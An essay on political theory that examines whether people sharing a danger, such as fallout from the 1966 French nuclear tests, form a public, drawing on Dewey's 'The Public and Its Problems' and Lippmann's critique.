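# Publics formed by shared consequences and global communities of fate

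## What it means to ask whether a shared danger makes a public

In political theory, a public is a group of people whom the actions of others affect so seriously that the effects seem to need controlling. The idea comes from John Dewey (1859–1952), an American philosopher who saw industry, fast transport and a world war make distant strangers depend on one another while democratic institutions failed to keep up. Narayan (2016), in *John Dewey*, reads him as a thinker about the whole interdependent world and not only about America. David Held (1951–2019), a British political theorist, addressed a later version of the same problem. After the Cold War, markets and pollution crossed borders while elections stayed within them, and he wanted to extend democratic institutions to regional and global bodies. Ulrich Beck (1944–2015), a German sociologist, wrote about the hazards that modern industry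 itself produces, such as the fallout that the Chernobyl reactor spread over Europe in 1986. The work of all three bears on whether people who face the same danger, but live under different governments and will never meet, can become a political body because of it. Nuclear weapons and climate change are the long-running cases of such a danger, and advanced AI is the new one.

On 11 September 1966 France exploded a 120-kiloton device, code-named Betelgeuse, from a balloon 600 metres above French Polynesia, where President Charles de Gaulle had travelled to watch. According to the International Disarmament Institute's *Fallout on Countries Downwind from French Pacific Nuclear Weapons Testing*, forecasts warned that the wind was blowing towards inhabited islands, but the test went ahead because de Gaulle had come to see it. *French nuclear tests in Polynesia* (Ruff, 2022), a survey by a physician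 who campaigns against nuclear weapons, attributes the decision to de Gaulle's insistence and impatience. Rain then brought radioactive debris down on Samoa, some 3,700 kilometres away. At New Zealand's monitoring station in Apia, the Samoan capital, the radioactivity falling on each square kilometre rose 1,850-fold. Over the following days, stations in Niue, the Cook Islands and Fiji also recorded raised levels.

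It is harder to say how much danger this amounted to. New Zealand's National Radiation Laboratory had expected very little. Its director explained in a newspaper report, *Fall-out Track After Tests*, that if the French kept to their plan, the debris would travel round the world before it reached the Cook Islands and would leave only slight traces there. After the September test, the same director gave the Christchurch *Press* figures that could have supported either alarm or reassurance, published in October 1966 under the headline *Samoan Fall-Out Heavy*. For one week, rainwater in Apia had carried four to five times the radioactivity permissible for continuous consumption, but averaged over a year, it came to about a tenth of the permissible level. Fiji had the highest average reading for radioactivity in the air, at under 2 per cent of the limit for continuous breathing.

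The people underneath had no part in the decision, and they had quite different relations to the state that made it. Samoa had been independent since 1962, Fiji was a British colony, and the Cook Islands and Niue were tied to NewZealand. But French Polynesia had a deputy in the French parliament, John Teariki. Obsarm's *Quand un député s’opposait à « l’atomisation de la Polynésie française »*, from a French group that monitors armaments, recalls the speech he made against the tests in front of de Gaulle on 7 September, four days before the explosion. So what did a family in Apia and a family in Suva have in common politically that September?

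### Population at risk, public, community and demos

At the least, both families belonged to a population at risk, a set of people who share some chance of suffering a harm. Its members need not know that it exists. An observer defines it, and its size depends on the observer's counting rule. The International Disarmament Institute, for example, counts the entire present population of nine countries where Australian or New Zealand instruments detected fallout from the French atmospheric tests of 1966 to 1974. That gives some 30 million people, about 24 million of them Australians. The count includes everyone born since the last test but excludes Peru, which also reported fallout.

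Ruff cites later estimates that the thyroids of one-year-olds in Peru and Madagascar absorbed more radiation in 1968 than those of one-year-olds in Tahiti, the most populous island of the territory where France was setting off the bombs. The estimated doses were 0.35 milligray (a unit of absorbed radiation) in Peru, 0.30 in Madagascar and 0.25 in Tahiti. These doses were small, but they show that a population at risk can be spread across two oceans and include infants.

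Dewey (1927), in *The public and its problems*, defines a public as the people whom the indirect consequences of others' dealings affect so much that those consequences are thought to need systematic care. Consequences are indirect when they fall on people who took no part in the dealings. Exposure alone does not make a public, because someone must also notice the effects and judge that they need regular attention. A monitoring station can only measure them. The members of a public need not know or like one another. A Samoan and a Fijian who both wanted the French tests controlled could belong to the same public without having any other connection.

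A community does need a connection that its members are aware of. Dewey writes that planets would form a community if they were aware of how the activities of each connected with those of the others and could use that knowledge to direct what they did. Each planet constantly pulls on all the others, but they are not a community because they are not aware of it. Some writers require feeling as well as knowledge. *Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) quotes the philosopher Will Kymlicka, for whom people share a community of fate only if they care about each other's fate and want to share it. On that stricter view, islanders who each wanted clean rain for their own island and gave no thought to the next one would form a public but not a community. People can also have close ties without forming a public. Dewey, for example, regards friendship as no business of the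 state unless its consequences begin to threaten other people.

"Demos" is the Greek word for a people, and in democratic theory it names a body of people who are both entitled and able to rule themselves by collective decisions. A group can meet one of these requirements without the other. List and Koenig-Archibugi distinguish between asking who belongs to a demos and asking what a demos must be able to do, and they argue that the debate has dwelt on membership and neglected ability. Their test is whether a collection of people can organise democratically so as to function as a state-like agent. In the case of fallout, people would have to agree on a common rule about bomb tests and then act on it. Usage varies, and Valentini (2014), in *No global demos, no global democracy?*, separates four accounts of the demos that sceptics about global democracy have relied on. The fuller sense, which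 requires both entitlement and ability, suits this subject best because a right to decide is of little use to people who cannot make decisions together.

In ordinary political language, people easily slide between these terms. "Humanity faces a danger" describes a population at risk, while "Humanity must decide what to do about it" refers to a demos. A speaker can go straight from the first sentence to the second, as though the danger had already created the body that would decide. This step assumes several further claims about what people know, what they think of one another and what they are able to do, any of which may be false.

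### Five conditions for a self-governing public

Five conditions must hold before affected people become a self-governing public:

1. **Exposure.** The same consequences reach all of them.
2. **Perception.** They see those consequences and trace them to a source.
3. **Mutual recognition.** They recognise one another as sharing the consequences.
4. **Organisation.** They set up some means of acting together.
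5. **Authority.** Their organisation gains authority over those who cause the consequences.

This working list combines what Dewey required with what later critics added, and none of the theorists sets it out in this form. Dewey held that to form a state, people must be able to perceive consequences and trace them to their origin, then choose representatives for the interests at stake, and then establish a government in which those representatives use their powers for the public and not for themselves. Perception, organisation and much of authority come from Dewey. Mutual recognition owes more to critics such as Kymlicka, who doubt that undergoing the same thing is enough to make people think of themselves as "we". The last two items on the list draw on List and Koenig-Archibugi's demand that a demos be able to act.

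This order is logical, and events need not follow it. Nobody can see or taste fallout, for example, so ordinary people's perception of it depended on a government organising first. People in the South Pacific could connect the rain in Apia with a French bomb because New Zealand had begun in 1957 to build a network of stations that sampled air, water, milk and fish.

Where no such network operated, people could fail to perceive shared consequences at all. The International Disarmament Institute describes the case of Terepa'i Moate, a doctor and later prime minister of the Cook Islands, who reported seeing the flash of a nuclear test from the island of Manihiki. In 2008 Moate told a conference that he had treated fatal cases of vomiting and diarrhoea and seen patients with enlarged thyroids, and that no one had connected these illnesses with nuclear testing. Nobody has studied whether they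 were connected. It therefore remains uncertain whether these islanders were a public that failed to form because they lacked information, or people who fell ill for some other reason. Dewey warned that observations of consequences are at least as open to error as observations of natural objects.

Mutual recognition can be missing even when each group sees its own trouble clearly. Someone in Apia who had read about the rainwater would have had little reason to think of infants in Lima or northern Madagascar. Estimates covering both those infants and the infants of Tahiti came decades later. The researchers used French military documents that stayed secret until 2013, when the infants of 1968 were in their forties.

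Australia's dealings with France show the gap between organisation and authority. As a state with its own diplomats and scientists, Australia was about as organised as any group of affected people could hope to be. In its *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1973) at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, the Australian government listed the protests it had sent to Paris since 1963 and complained that they had drawn no reply for nine years. When the two governments held talks in April 1973, France would not agree to stop or disclose the dates or expected size of the next explosions. This is one litigant's account, but nothing in it suggests that being organised gave Australia any authority over the tests.

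### Two questions: what happens, and what ought to happen

Whether a shared danger produces a public is a causal question. Historians can answer it, at least roughly, by showing how many of the five conditions were met in a given case and whether the danger brought them about. The answer may well be partial, since a danger can lead people to perceive it and organise without ever giving them authority. The size of the danger does not settle the question either. In September 1963 the French government complained that Australia was protesting against tests that France had not yet carried out, although in 1962 Australia had agreed to American use of Christmas Island, where the United States then exploded some twenty devices. The Australian government denied that it had let other countries' tests pass without protest. Both governments were defending themselves, but their quarrel raises the possibility,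 which any causal account has to allow for, that people respond to who is causing a hazard as well as to the hazard itself.

Whether being affected gives people a right to decide is a normative question, so evidence about who organised and who stayed quiet cannot answer it. The infants in Lima organised nothing, but if being affected gives anyone a claim, they had one. Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it.

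Australia's case shows what such a claim can look like and how much it can leave open. The application distinguished between controlled and uncontrolled sources of radiation. With a controlled source, a state can limit the dose and weigh the risk to its people against the benefit to them. It cannot do this with fallout from another country's bomb, and the Australian government objected that people in the southern hemisphere were receiving doses over which their own states had no control. It claimed an "independent right to determine what acts shall take place within its territory", including whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. This right to refuse would have let Australia keep French fallout out of its air, but it belonged to Australia as a state and would not have given Australians a vote on French defence policy. A claim by Samoans, Fijians and Peruvians to decide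 the matter jointly, as people affected by the tests, would have been different and much larger.

The causal and normative questions often appear together. In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi asks whether humanity can govern itself collectively in the face of climate change, nuclear weapons, new technologies and other global problems, and examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and whether it is desirable. Answering yes to one question does not imply yes to the other. People may organise effectively around a danger without having the right to overrule those who see it differently, and people with every right to a say may never find one another. Dewey's theory mainly addresses the causal question. He wanted to explain how states come about, and he warned that anyone too concerned with what the state ought to be was likely to unwittingly doctor the facts to fit a conclusion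 already chosen.

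## Dewey's definition of a public by indirect consequences

In the first two chapters of *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey tries to explain the state without any special force, starting from the observable fact that what people do affects others. He thought earlier theorists, who attributed the state to causes such as a political instinct or the will of God, had all made the mistake of redescribing the result and calling it a cause. To him, saying that people form states because man is a political animal was like saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to put people to sleep.

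### From an act to a state

Set out in order, the argument has seven steps:

1. People act together, and their acts have consequences.
2. Some consequences stay with the people who took part, while others fall on outsiders.
3. People notice some of the consequences that fall on outsiders and connect them with the acts behind them.
4. Having noticed, they want to secure the consequences they like and prevent the ones they dislike. This gives those affected a common interest in controlling the acts.
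5. Outsiders have no hand in the acts, so they can control them only by indirect means.
6. Certain people become officials, whose job is to look after the outsiders' interest.
7. A public organised through officials is a state.

Dewey regards everything up to the need for indirect control as plain fact. His hypothesis is that the people "indirectly and seriously affected for good or for evil" form a group distinct enough to deserve a name, and that the organisation of this group explains political life. The sociologist Noortje Marres, who uses Dewey's theory to study how technology draws people into politics, lists harm among the features of the consequences that generate a public. That fits most of Dewey's cases, but his definition also includes effects "for good", which the public may want to promote. For example, communities tax people without children to pay for schools because they think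 education has important consequences for everyone.

Dewey's simplest example is a conversation between A and B, in which either may be helped or harmed. If the effects go no further, the conversation is private. If it turns out to affect the welfare of many other people, it takes on a public character, whether the speakers are a king and his prime minister, Catiline (a Roman senator who plotted to seize power) and a fellow conspirator, or merchants planning to monopolise a market. The merchants hold no office and may be meeting in somebody's dining room, but their talk is a public matter because other people will pay more for bread as a result.

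"Public" in this sense is neither a term of praise nor a synonym for "social". War, one of the most regular public activities, has often been ruinous, and grocers and farmers serve their neighbours through private business.

The blood feud takes the argument further because the people affected act to limit the harm. Before there were courts, an injury and the revenge for it directly concerned only two parties, but their friends and relatives readily joined in, and a quarrel could draw in large numbers of people and last for generations. Injuries and feuds had long existed, but according to Dewey, a public came into existence only when people recognized the harm to whole families and wanted it stopped. That public introduced composition, which means settling an injury by agreed compensation, and other ways of keeping quarrels local.

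A cousin who takes up a sword complicates the example, because he is no longer an outsider once he causes new injuries. Dewey could answer that the cousin had no part in the original quarrel, and that the feud also hurt relatives who never fought. Even so, a person can belong to a public and act in ways that the public needs to control, like a city dweller who breathes smoke from other people's fires and lights one too.

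Dewey names no particular feud or society, and Marres fairly describes this part of the book as speculative history. His better-documented case is the growth of royal justice in England, where feudal and local courts administered most justice until the twelfth century. To gain more revenue and prestige, the kings claimed that offences local courts had always handled were breaches of the king's peace, and they extended this claim until royal justice had a monopoly. Dewey says that a measure meant to enrich a dynasty became a public function simply by growing. In this case the officials came first, and no group of affected people had asked for them. The seven steps therefore explain the purpose of a state better than the origin of any particular state.

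### Why the public is found among those who bear the consequences

Dewey defines a public by the indirect consequences its members share, even if they have never done anything together. He does not look for it among people who act together, such as voters or crowds, because he holds that every deliberate act is the work of individuals. Particular people decide whether to grow wheat, where to invest and whether to go to war. Even when a mob seems to act as one, a few people who know what they are doing are steering it. A theorist who looks for the public among people who act will find only individuals, and will then be tempted either to invent a collective will or to conclude that the public is a fiction that masks private ambition.

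A public can act only through particular people, whom Dewey calls its officials. These include voters, who are supposed to represent the public interest when they vote, and in a footnote he extends the idea to parents, as officers of the family's interest. He defines "government" and "officers" by the work they do, not by the institutions people usually associate with them. A public that crossed borders would therefore need people to look after its interests, but they would not have to sit in anything like a national parliament.

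Dewey argues that people should obey officials, who are ordinary individuals, because officials exercise "the authority of recognized consequences". A magistrate may forbid a revenge killing because feuds injure people outside the quarrel and those people have recognised the injury, not because the magistrate wills it. If authority came from somebody's will, one could always ask why that will should count for more than another, and in the end the only answer would be superior force. Dewey therefore denies that laws are commands. He compares them to the banks of a stream, which direct the water without commanding it. The law of contract, for example, sets conditions under which people can make agreements and know what will follow from them. The image had an earlier source in Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English theorist of sovereignty. In a 1918 paper on Hobbes, Dewey had quoted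 a passage that compares laws to river banks (Pedersen, 2019, *John Dewey on Public Office and Representative Democracy*).

The phrase about authority combines an explanation with a justification. People wanted a magistrate because they recognised the damage done by feuds, and that damage is also a reason to have one. It does not show that any particular ruling is fair. Dewey accepts this, and says that his conception of the state implies nothing about whether a given political act or system is reasonable. An official also remains a private person with family, class and financial interests, so there is always a risk that he will use the office for his own benefit.

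Pedersen gives officials a still larger place, arguing that it only makes sense to think of a public in terms of the offices that represent it, so that the public is the state. Dewey does write that the public is a political state, but he qualifies this with "Then and in so far", which makes it conditional on representatives already being at work. Elsewhere he describes the public in itself as unorganised and formless, and he writes of new publics that remain inchoate for a long time because institutions built for older publics obstruct them. These new publics could not exist if a public were nothing but its offices. Pedersen's reading works better as an account of how a public acts. On that point it has support in current scholarship on administration, where Whetsell (2024) also takes from Dewey the idea that officials are agents of the people affected.

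### Consequences as the source of borders

Dewey thinks the consequences that create publics also explain why there are many states rather than one. He grants that many theories are compatible with separate states, but he says that only a theory based on recognised consequences can count their existence as evidence in its favour. Anyone who derives the state from universal reason has to explain why there are separate states on either side of a barrier such as a mountain range.

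Dewey argues that people can be too close to one another to need a state. He quotes W. H. Hudson's description of a Wiltshire village where, if a man at one end drops an axe on his foot, the news travels a mile to the other end, and every villager pictures the blade and the blood and almost feels the wound. People who live like this see at once how they affect one another and can manage with custom. They need special officials only when families have joined into clans and clans into tribes, and the effects of their actions have become harder to follow.

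People can also be too far apart to form a public. When seas, mountains, and unfamiliar languages and religions separate two groups, what one does has no appreciable effect on the other, except in war, so they have no common interest. The state belongs somewhere between these extremes, and whatever stops consequences from spreading tends to set its border. Dewey expects such borders to be blurred, because neighbourhoods shade into states, and states can become part of something larger through alliances and federations.

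Explaining borders by barriers to consequences works better for an isolated valley than for an empire. The same fallout reached French Polynesia, which had a deputy in the French parliament, and Samoa, which had none. No barrier to consequences explains the border between them. Dewey has a reply, since he says the signs of a public are notably absent from empires that conquerors hold together by collecting taxes and soldiers. But this reply weakens his evidence. If a border that matches a natural barrier confirms the theory, and one that does not is blamed on a defective state, it is hard to see what border could count against the theory. The claim is safer as an account of where the need for common government begins and ends, because actual borders also depend on who won past wars.

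On that more modest version, technology can leave borders that no longer match publics. Dewey holds that tools, transport and communications shape people's occupations, which shape the consequences of what they do. Those consequences create publics with different interests. When a machine carries the effects of an act across a mountain range or an ocean, people on both sides may come to belong to the same public, although the borders have not changed.

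They will not necessarily become one state, or even one public for every purpose. Fallout spreads with the wind and a fall in the price of wheat spreads through trade, so they can affect different people. Narayan observes that no two publics are likely to have the same members. Without the barriers, a Samoan would belong to one public with Fijians over fallout and perhaps to another with Australian farmers over prices.

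The right institutions would not appear by themselves either. According to Dewey, a new public has to break existing political forms, which is hard because those forms are also the regular means of making changes. People within a country can at least press their own legislature to reform itself, but people on two sides of a border have no common legislature.

Dewey's account of borders does not address harms that cross a border when news of them does not. A mountain range used to stop both raiders and news of their raids, but modern technology can spread harm without spreading information about it. Radioactive rain, for example, fell in places that had no monitoring station. People may therefore be affected long before they know it, and it is then unclear whether they are a public at all.

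### Affected, or aware of being affected?

In some passages, Dewey treats lasting, extensive and serious consequences as sufficient to bring a public into existence. Elsewhere he says that the perception of such consequences is the source of a public, or that recognition constitutes it. His formal definition contains both ideas, since it includes everyone affected, but only where "it is deemed necessary" to take care of the consequences.

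Commentators disagree on the same point. Marres reads Dewey as defining the public solely by a particular chain of effects. For Narayan, a public forms when people become aware of the consequences and find them unacceptable. The two readings identify much the same group when people know what is happening to them, so they differ clearly only when people don't know.

Suppose a smelter puts lead into a river, a town downstream drinks the water, and nobody suspects anything for twenty years. If being affected is enough to form a public, the town has contained one since the first year, but if recognition is needed, it has contained none. In the twentieth year, a chemist in the capital tests the water and tells a minister that the smelter must be controlled, but nobody tells the town. On Narayan's reading there is still no public, because the people drinking the water are not conscious of the contamination.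 On the wording of Dewey's formal definition there may well be one, since somebody now deems control necessary and Dewey does not require that person to live in the town.

Both readings have a problem. If a public depends on recognition, the owner of the smelter can prevent one from forming by hiding the test results, and the definition excludes the people who most need protection. If exposure is enough, the word "public" explains very little about why people set up governments, which is what Dewey wanted to explain. Apart from the effects of the lead, the town behaved in year nineteen as it would have with clean water.

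Calhoun (2013), in *The Problematic Public*, suggests a way to keep both. He reads Dewey as saying that a public forms objectively from everyone affected and becomes effective subjectively once it is organised and aware of itself. Calhoun compares this to Karl Marx's distinction between a class in itself, whose members merely share an economic position, and a class for itself, whose members know it and act on it. Much in Dewey's book supports this reading. At the start of the third chapter, Dewey considers the objection that until recently publics were not conscious of being publics. He answers, without denying that they were publics, that he defines states by the function they perform. He adds that a public's primary problem is to recognise itself, which suggests that it exists before it does so.

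The remaining case is the first nineteen years, when nobody anywhere thought that anything needed control. The formal definition implies that there was no public in those years, and it seems best to follow it. On this view, a public exists once somebody judges that the effects need care, and its members are everyone exposed to them. The townspeople are a population at risk until the chemist's report and an inchoate public after it, and that public includes everyone whom the lead had already harmed. Concealment can delay the public, which is a real drawback of this view, but it cannot shrink the membership once the truth comes out. Between these two conditions is a third, in which parents can see that something is wrong with their children but do not connect it with the river. Dewey says that people feel such consequences but do not perceive them.

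### Who judges, and how serious an effect must be

Dewey writes "it is deemed necessary" without specifying who decides. The chemist is a convenient choice, but it is unclear what gives her the right to decide for the town. Narayan says society decides, so an act becomes public when a society thinks its consequences are important enough to control. This is vague but usable within one country. When the consequences cross a border, there may be no single society to judge them. For example, the Australian government wanted the French tests stopped, and the French government did not.

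Letting the affected people decide is appealing, and Dewey can answer the objection that it is circular because a public would have to exist to make the judgement that creates it. He holds that only individuals think and choose, so individuals can judge separately that a feud must stop and become a public as a result. Children are a harder case because they cannot make the judgement themselves. Dewey describes them, along with other dependants, as especially the wards of the public. Somebody else must judge for them, but a theory that left the whole matter to experts would not be Dewey's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* traces his distrust of elites to his earliest political writings, where he argued that the position of the wise few tends to distort their view of the public interest.

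Dewey's best reply is that no one's judgement is final. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, what is public depends on judgements about what counts as a consequence, whom it concerns and what is important enough to need control, and Dewey deliberately leaves the content of these judgements open. He treats them as hypotheses to be tested: a chemist or a parent may propose that the smelter needs controlling, officials try out a rule, and the people downstream find out whether it helps. This is a good answer inside a state, because a legislature can repeal a rule that fails, but it is weaker across a border, because the government whose conduct is in question can refuse to take part in the experiment.

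Dewey judges how important consequences are by how far they reach in space or time, whether they are settled and recurrent, and whether anyone can repair them. A visit to the dentist concerns the patient's health and the dentist's income, but the practice of dentistry affects so many people that the state examines and licenses dentists. An adult can rarely make up for the education a neglected child has missed, so the state sets rules for parents. These criteria are all matters of degree, so Dewey expects no clear line and says that people have to discover by experiment where private business ends.

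The criteria can conflict. Fallout from the French tests crossed an ocean and recurred with each new series, but many of the individual doses were small. A dam that has never failed causes no recurrent harm, but the damage from its collapse would be irreparable. Dewey does not say how to weigh the criteria. He would presumably say that the weights vary with the circumstances and that people learn them by trial. This is reasonable for dentistry, but less so for a disaster that can happen only once, because people would learn from it too late. He could argue that the risk of irreparable harm justifies acting early, and he does approve of safety rules for dangerous machines because the injuries are irretrievable.

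But Dewey also says in the second chapter that the state characteristically deals with old and established behaviour, while new ideas and inventions belong to private initiative. He adds that people would have destroyed most inventions as wicked if they had foreseen how those inventions would change their habits. He does not say whether a public should wait because an invention is new or act because it could do irreparable harm, when both are true.

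### Publics that rest on a mistake

Dewey uses religion to show how the line between public and private moves. For much of history, people believed that the gods would punish a whole city for the impiety of a few, sending famine, plague and defeat. Worship was therefore a public matter, temples were public buildings and priests were public officials. Dewey even says that, given this belief, persecution was as justifiable as organised hostility to any crime. Religion became private when people came to think that faith and unbelief had serious consequences only for the believer or unbeliever, although the actual consequences had not changed.

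It seems, then, that a mistaken belief can create a public. Defining publics by actual effects rules this out, because if impiety causes no plagues, nobody was suffering its consequences. Under a definition based on what people believe the effects to be, the city had a public, complete with officials, organised around a danger that did not exist. The religious case supports the second definition, as does Dewey's remark that a transaction is private when its consequences are confined "or are thought to be confined" to those engaged in it.

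Dewey can reply that a public can exist even if its judgement is unsound. He says that mistakes about consequences can accumulate into laws that do more harm than what they were meant to control. Narayan makes the same point with modern cases, noting that publics formed to resist the abolition of slavery and votes for women. On this view, one can study a public, as one might study a market, without assuming that it gets things right.

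That is a fair reply, but people can recognise only consequences that exist. If officials' authority comes from recognised consequences, then priests who punished the impious had power and a following but lacked authority in Dewey's sense, however sincere everyone was. His remark that persecution was justifiable can then mean only that it followed from what people believed. The persecution did have real consequences, and they fell on families who had taken no part in deciding on it. Narayan points out that publics can form in response to other publics, and those families could have formed one.

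## Why affected people fail to form a public, and Dewey on the world scale

By Dewey's definition, the industrial world should be full of publics, because factories, banks and railways affect enormous numbers of people who have no part in running them, and many of those people want the effects controlled. But in the fourth chapter of *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey finds that the United States of the 1920s has many officials but hardly any public for them to represent. He calls this the eclipse of the public, and notes that only about half of eligible voters voted. The people who share the consequences exist, but they cannot find one another or say what they have in common.

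Part of Dewey's explanation is institutional. Americans inherited their political habits from small settlements, where neighbours who wanted their children to read built a schoolhouse, hired a teacher through a committee and paid him out of taxes. Railways, telegraphs and newspapers then joined those settlements into a continental economy, and Americans patched the old political forms to cover it. Party machines filled the gap between government and voters. Dewey gives the example of child labour, which the Supreme Court had denied Congress the power to regulate. Every party's platform asked for that power, and the last three presidents from the governing party endorsed the idea. Yet a constitutional amendment to grant it fell far short of ratification by the required three-quarters of the states. People had recognised the harm and leading politicians agreed about it, so ignorance cannot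 fully explain the failure.

### Too much public

People often cannot trace consequences to a source, so Dewey writes that many are "felt rather than perceived". The old political principles are little help. A shipper who distrusts central government finds that railway rates are too high and that his own state cannot control lines that run through ten others, so he calls for federal regulation. An investor who has always favoured central government sees that regulation would reduce his income and complains of paternalism. Dewey also doubts that one voter in a thousand reads the pages of tariff rates, or that reading them would help much.

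Dewey insists that the trouble is "too much public", and too many publics, rather than a lack of people with common interests. Every large enterprise affects its own set of outsiders, and these sets overlap, with little to hold them together. The same person may have a stake in railway rates, milk prices and the city's tram service, but cannot follow all three for long. In city politics, Dewey sees bursts of intense interest in trams and food markets, followed by indifference.

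The issues also change while people are still working them out. During the First World War the federal government invested in a plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make nitrogen compounds, which both farmers and armies needed. Politicians were still arguing over what to do with the plant when inventors found cheaper methods of making nitrates.

Other interests also compete with politics for people's attention. Dewey observes that talk of politics soon ends in a yawn, while talk of motor cars and actresses goes on at a lively pace. He thinks that cinema and radio distract citizens, though he does not suppose that anyone invented them to do so.

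This part of the diagnosis rests on observation rather than measurement. A survey described by the American journalist Walter Lippmann in *The Phantom Public* (1925) comes closer to a test. After Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, in which 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible people voted, two researchers had thousands of residents interviewed about why people had not voted. About 30 per cent of the abstainers claimed a serious obstacle, such as illness or a child to look after. About a quarter of those interviewed said they were wholly uninterested. Others said that politics was rotten, that a husband objected or that they were afraid to tell their age. These answers fit Dewey's picture of apathy but do not show what caused it. Turnout at presidential elections also fell, from about 81 per cent in 1896 to 52 per cent in 1920, but this does not prove that former voters had lost interest, because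 the number of eligible voters had trebled and many women were voting in a presidential election for the first time in 1920.

### The war and the American farmer

Dewey took the term "Great Society" from the English political scientist Graham Wallas and used it for large-scale interdependence that nobody governs. He cited the First World War as proof that this interdependence had become worldwide. The war drew in every continent, joined countries as far apart as Britain and Japan, and mobilised finance, industry and opinion along with soldiers. Travellers could not cash their letters of credit even in countries that were not fighting. Dewey compared this with how the Roman Empire gathered the Mediterranean peoples into one system, except that this time no political organisation included all the countries that now depended on one another.

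The experience of American farmers shows how the effects travelled. Wartime demand raised food prices, politicians urged farmers to grow more, and many took on mortgages to do so. When peace came, impoverished European countries could not buy even as much food as before the war. Their currencies had lost value and much of the world's gold had moved to the United States. Meanwhile the farmers still had their debts, and their taxes, wage bills and machinery costs had gone up. Dewey says that they had no more control over this than over the climate.

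A farmer in Iowa and a family in Vienna that could not afford imported flour were therefore caught up in the same chain of events, but neither had much reason to think of the other. The farmer would have noticed the price of wheat and the date of the next mortgage payment. Farmers did organise, and their plight became an issue in American politics. Lippmann mentions the large selling agencies they set up to defend themselves. But they organised as producers and as Americans, because they could act through a Congress and a farm trade that already existed. The war was a worldwide event, yet it strengthened many people's sense that they belonged to separate nations. Dewey notes that it aroused nationalism everywhere in the "so-called backward countries".

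The war shows that countries can depend on one another without any common organisation. The world economy was already closely connected before 1914, and Narayan cites estimates that trade grew by about 4 per cent a year through the later nineteenth century. Dewey calls the war a normal manifestation of an unintegrated society, which suggests that it shows what happens when nobody governs interdependence. That is less clear, because the war spread partly through government orders. Colonies supplied troops because an empire required them to, which is a kind of political organisation, though not the kind Dewey had in mind.

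For interdependence to become what Dewey calls the Great Community, people would have to understand how they affect one another, discuss those effects and direct them together. Telegraphs and cheap printing had supplied the physical means, but people lacked shared symbols that would let them picture and discuss the new connections.

### Lippmann's case for a smaller role

Lippmann accepted that citizens were bewildered, and Dewey acknowledged his debt to him in a footnote, but they disagreed about whether anything could be done. Lippmann thought nobody could live up to democratic theory's ideal of the competent citizen. He had been reading a civics textbook of some 500 pages that covered trusts, railways, banks and farms, and he counted twelve separate problems in its eleven pages on cities alone. The book never explained how someone with a living to earn and children to bring up could keep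 track of them all. Lippmann could not do so himself, even though following public affairs was his main occupation.

Lippmann bases his argument on a distinction between agents, who carry out a piece of business, and bystanders, who have opinions about it. Agents plant, build, hire, bargain and draft laws, while bystanders can only support or oppose what agents propose. He compares voting to enlisting, since a vote supports one side but cannot express the voter's thoughts on policy. He also compares the public to a theatre audience that arrives halfway through the third act, stays long enough to identify the hero and the villain, and leaves before the end.

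Such an audience should intervene only in a crisis, and it should not try to settle the merits of the dispute. It should look for rough signs of which party is willing to live under a workable rule, and back that party against the one that merely wants its own way, so that the agents can negotiate. Lippmann calls the public that supposedly directs events a phantom. In his theory, the members of the public change with the issue. In a railway strike they may be the farmers who need the trains, and in a dispute over farm tariffs they may include the railwaymen.

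Lippmann knew that decisions made far away could harm people. A neighbour of his had borrowed money to grow potatoes, and when unseen merchants in New York refused them, the loss was as baffling as a plague of locusts. But Lippmann did not want a larger authority to match the larger market, because central governments are remote from the people they govern and from the facts. He thought international affairs and industrial relations were the two great centres of anarchy in modern life, and he proposed to deal with them piecemeal. He argued that governments would have fewer disputes to fight over if they stopped acting as advocates for businessmen in their quarrels abroad.

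Lippmann's theory has trouble with people who are harmed by an activity they have no part in. The family in Apia whose rainwater carried French fallout was neither an agent in the test nor a spectator, since the fallout came down on its own roof. Lippmann prefers a settlement among the interests directly involved because he thinks only they know what the trouble is, but the people downwind may have no part in that settlement. The theory also has trouble with slow harm. Lippmann himself says that public opinion does not challenge power that provokes no crisis, so a town unknowingly drinking contaminated water can expect nothing from the public until someone else raises the alarm.

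### Dewey's answer and what it leaves unproved

Dewey replied that Lippmann mistook the conditions of the 1920s for permanent limits. Narayan emphasizes that Lippmann and those who agreed with him thought the masses could never grasp so complex a society, while Dewey blamed causes that people could change. These included economic causes, such as work in which people had no say and schools that taught the merits of the existing system.

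Dewey expects experts to discover facts and make them known. Other people need not be able to do the research, but they must be able to judge how it bears on their common concerns. He compares them to someone wearing a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Experts who rule without hearing from the people they govern lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and become a class with its own interests. Dewey also denies that intelligence is purely innate. A mechanic of the 1920s could talk about amperes as Isaac Newton could not, because other people's discoveries had entered ordinary tools and speech.

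The findings have to reach people continually. Dewey wants the daily press to publish the results of social research, so that news connects events with their causes instead of presenting one shock after another. Lippmann had already objected that almost nobody read the accounts railways published, and that if radio let everyone hear everything that was going on, people would probably tune in to the Prince of Wales. Dewey grants that few would read a daily edition of a sociology journal. He relies on art to make people care about such material, which he thinks novelists and dramatists have shown it can do.

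Dewey's last requirement is local community. He says that print only partly informs people until they discuss what they read with those around them, and that lasting attachments grow only where people meet face to face. He doubts that people will have much effective regard for distant peoples unless they first learn to understand their neighbours.

Dewey admits that his conditions are indispensable but may not be enough, and he does not try to explain how they might come about. He argues that nobody can tell how well ordinary people would judge policy until inquiry and publicity have replaced secrecy and propaganda. That is a fair answer to anyone who calls the public incapable, but it means that his own confidence in the public is also untested.

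Dewey's argument also contains a circle. A public needs honest information to find itself, but Dewey says that until it does, people who profit from controlling opinion will meet no resistance when they tamper with that information. He does not say what would break the circle. Better technology alone has not done it. Bjørkdahl's *Lippmann, Dewey, and Democracy in a Hailstorm* introduces a return to the dispute almost a century later by describing a president who could reach the whole country at once and used that ability to send a stream of divisive tweets.

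The local part of Dewey's answer is the hardest to extend across borders. People who have learned to talk with their neighbours may find it easier to understand strangers, but close neighbourhoods can also be suspicious of outsiders, and Dewey does not explain how understanding would spread from Ohio to Samoa. The shoe comparison also fails for hazards such as fallout, which people cannot feel.

### Dewey's writings of 1946

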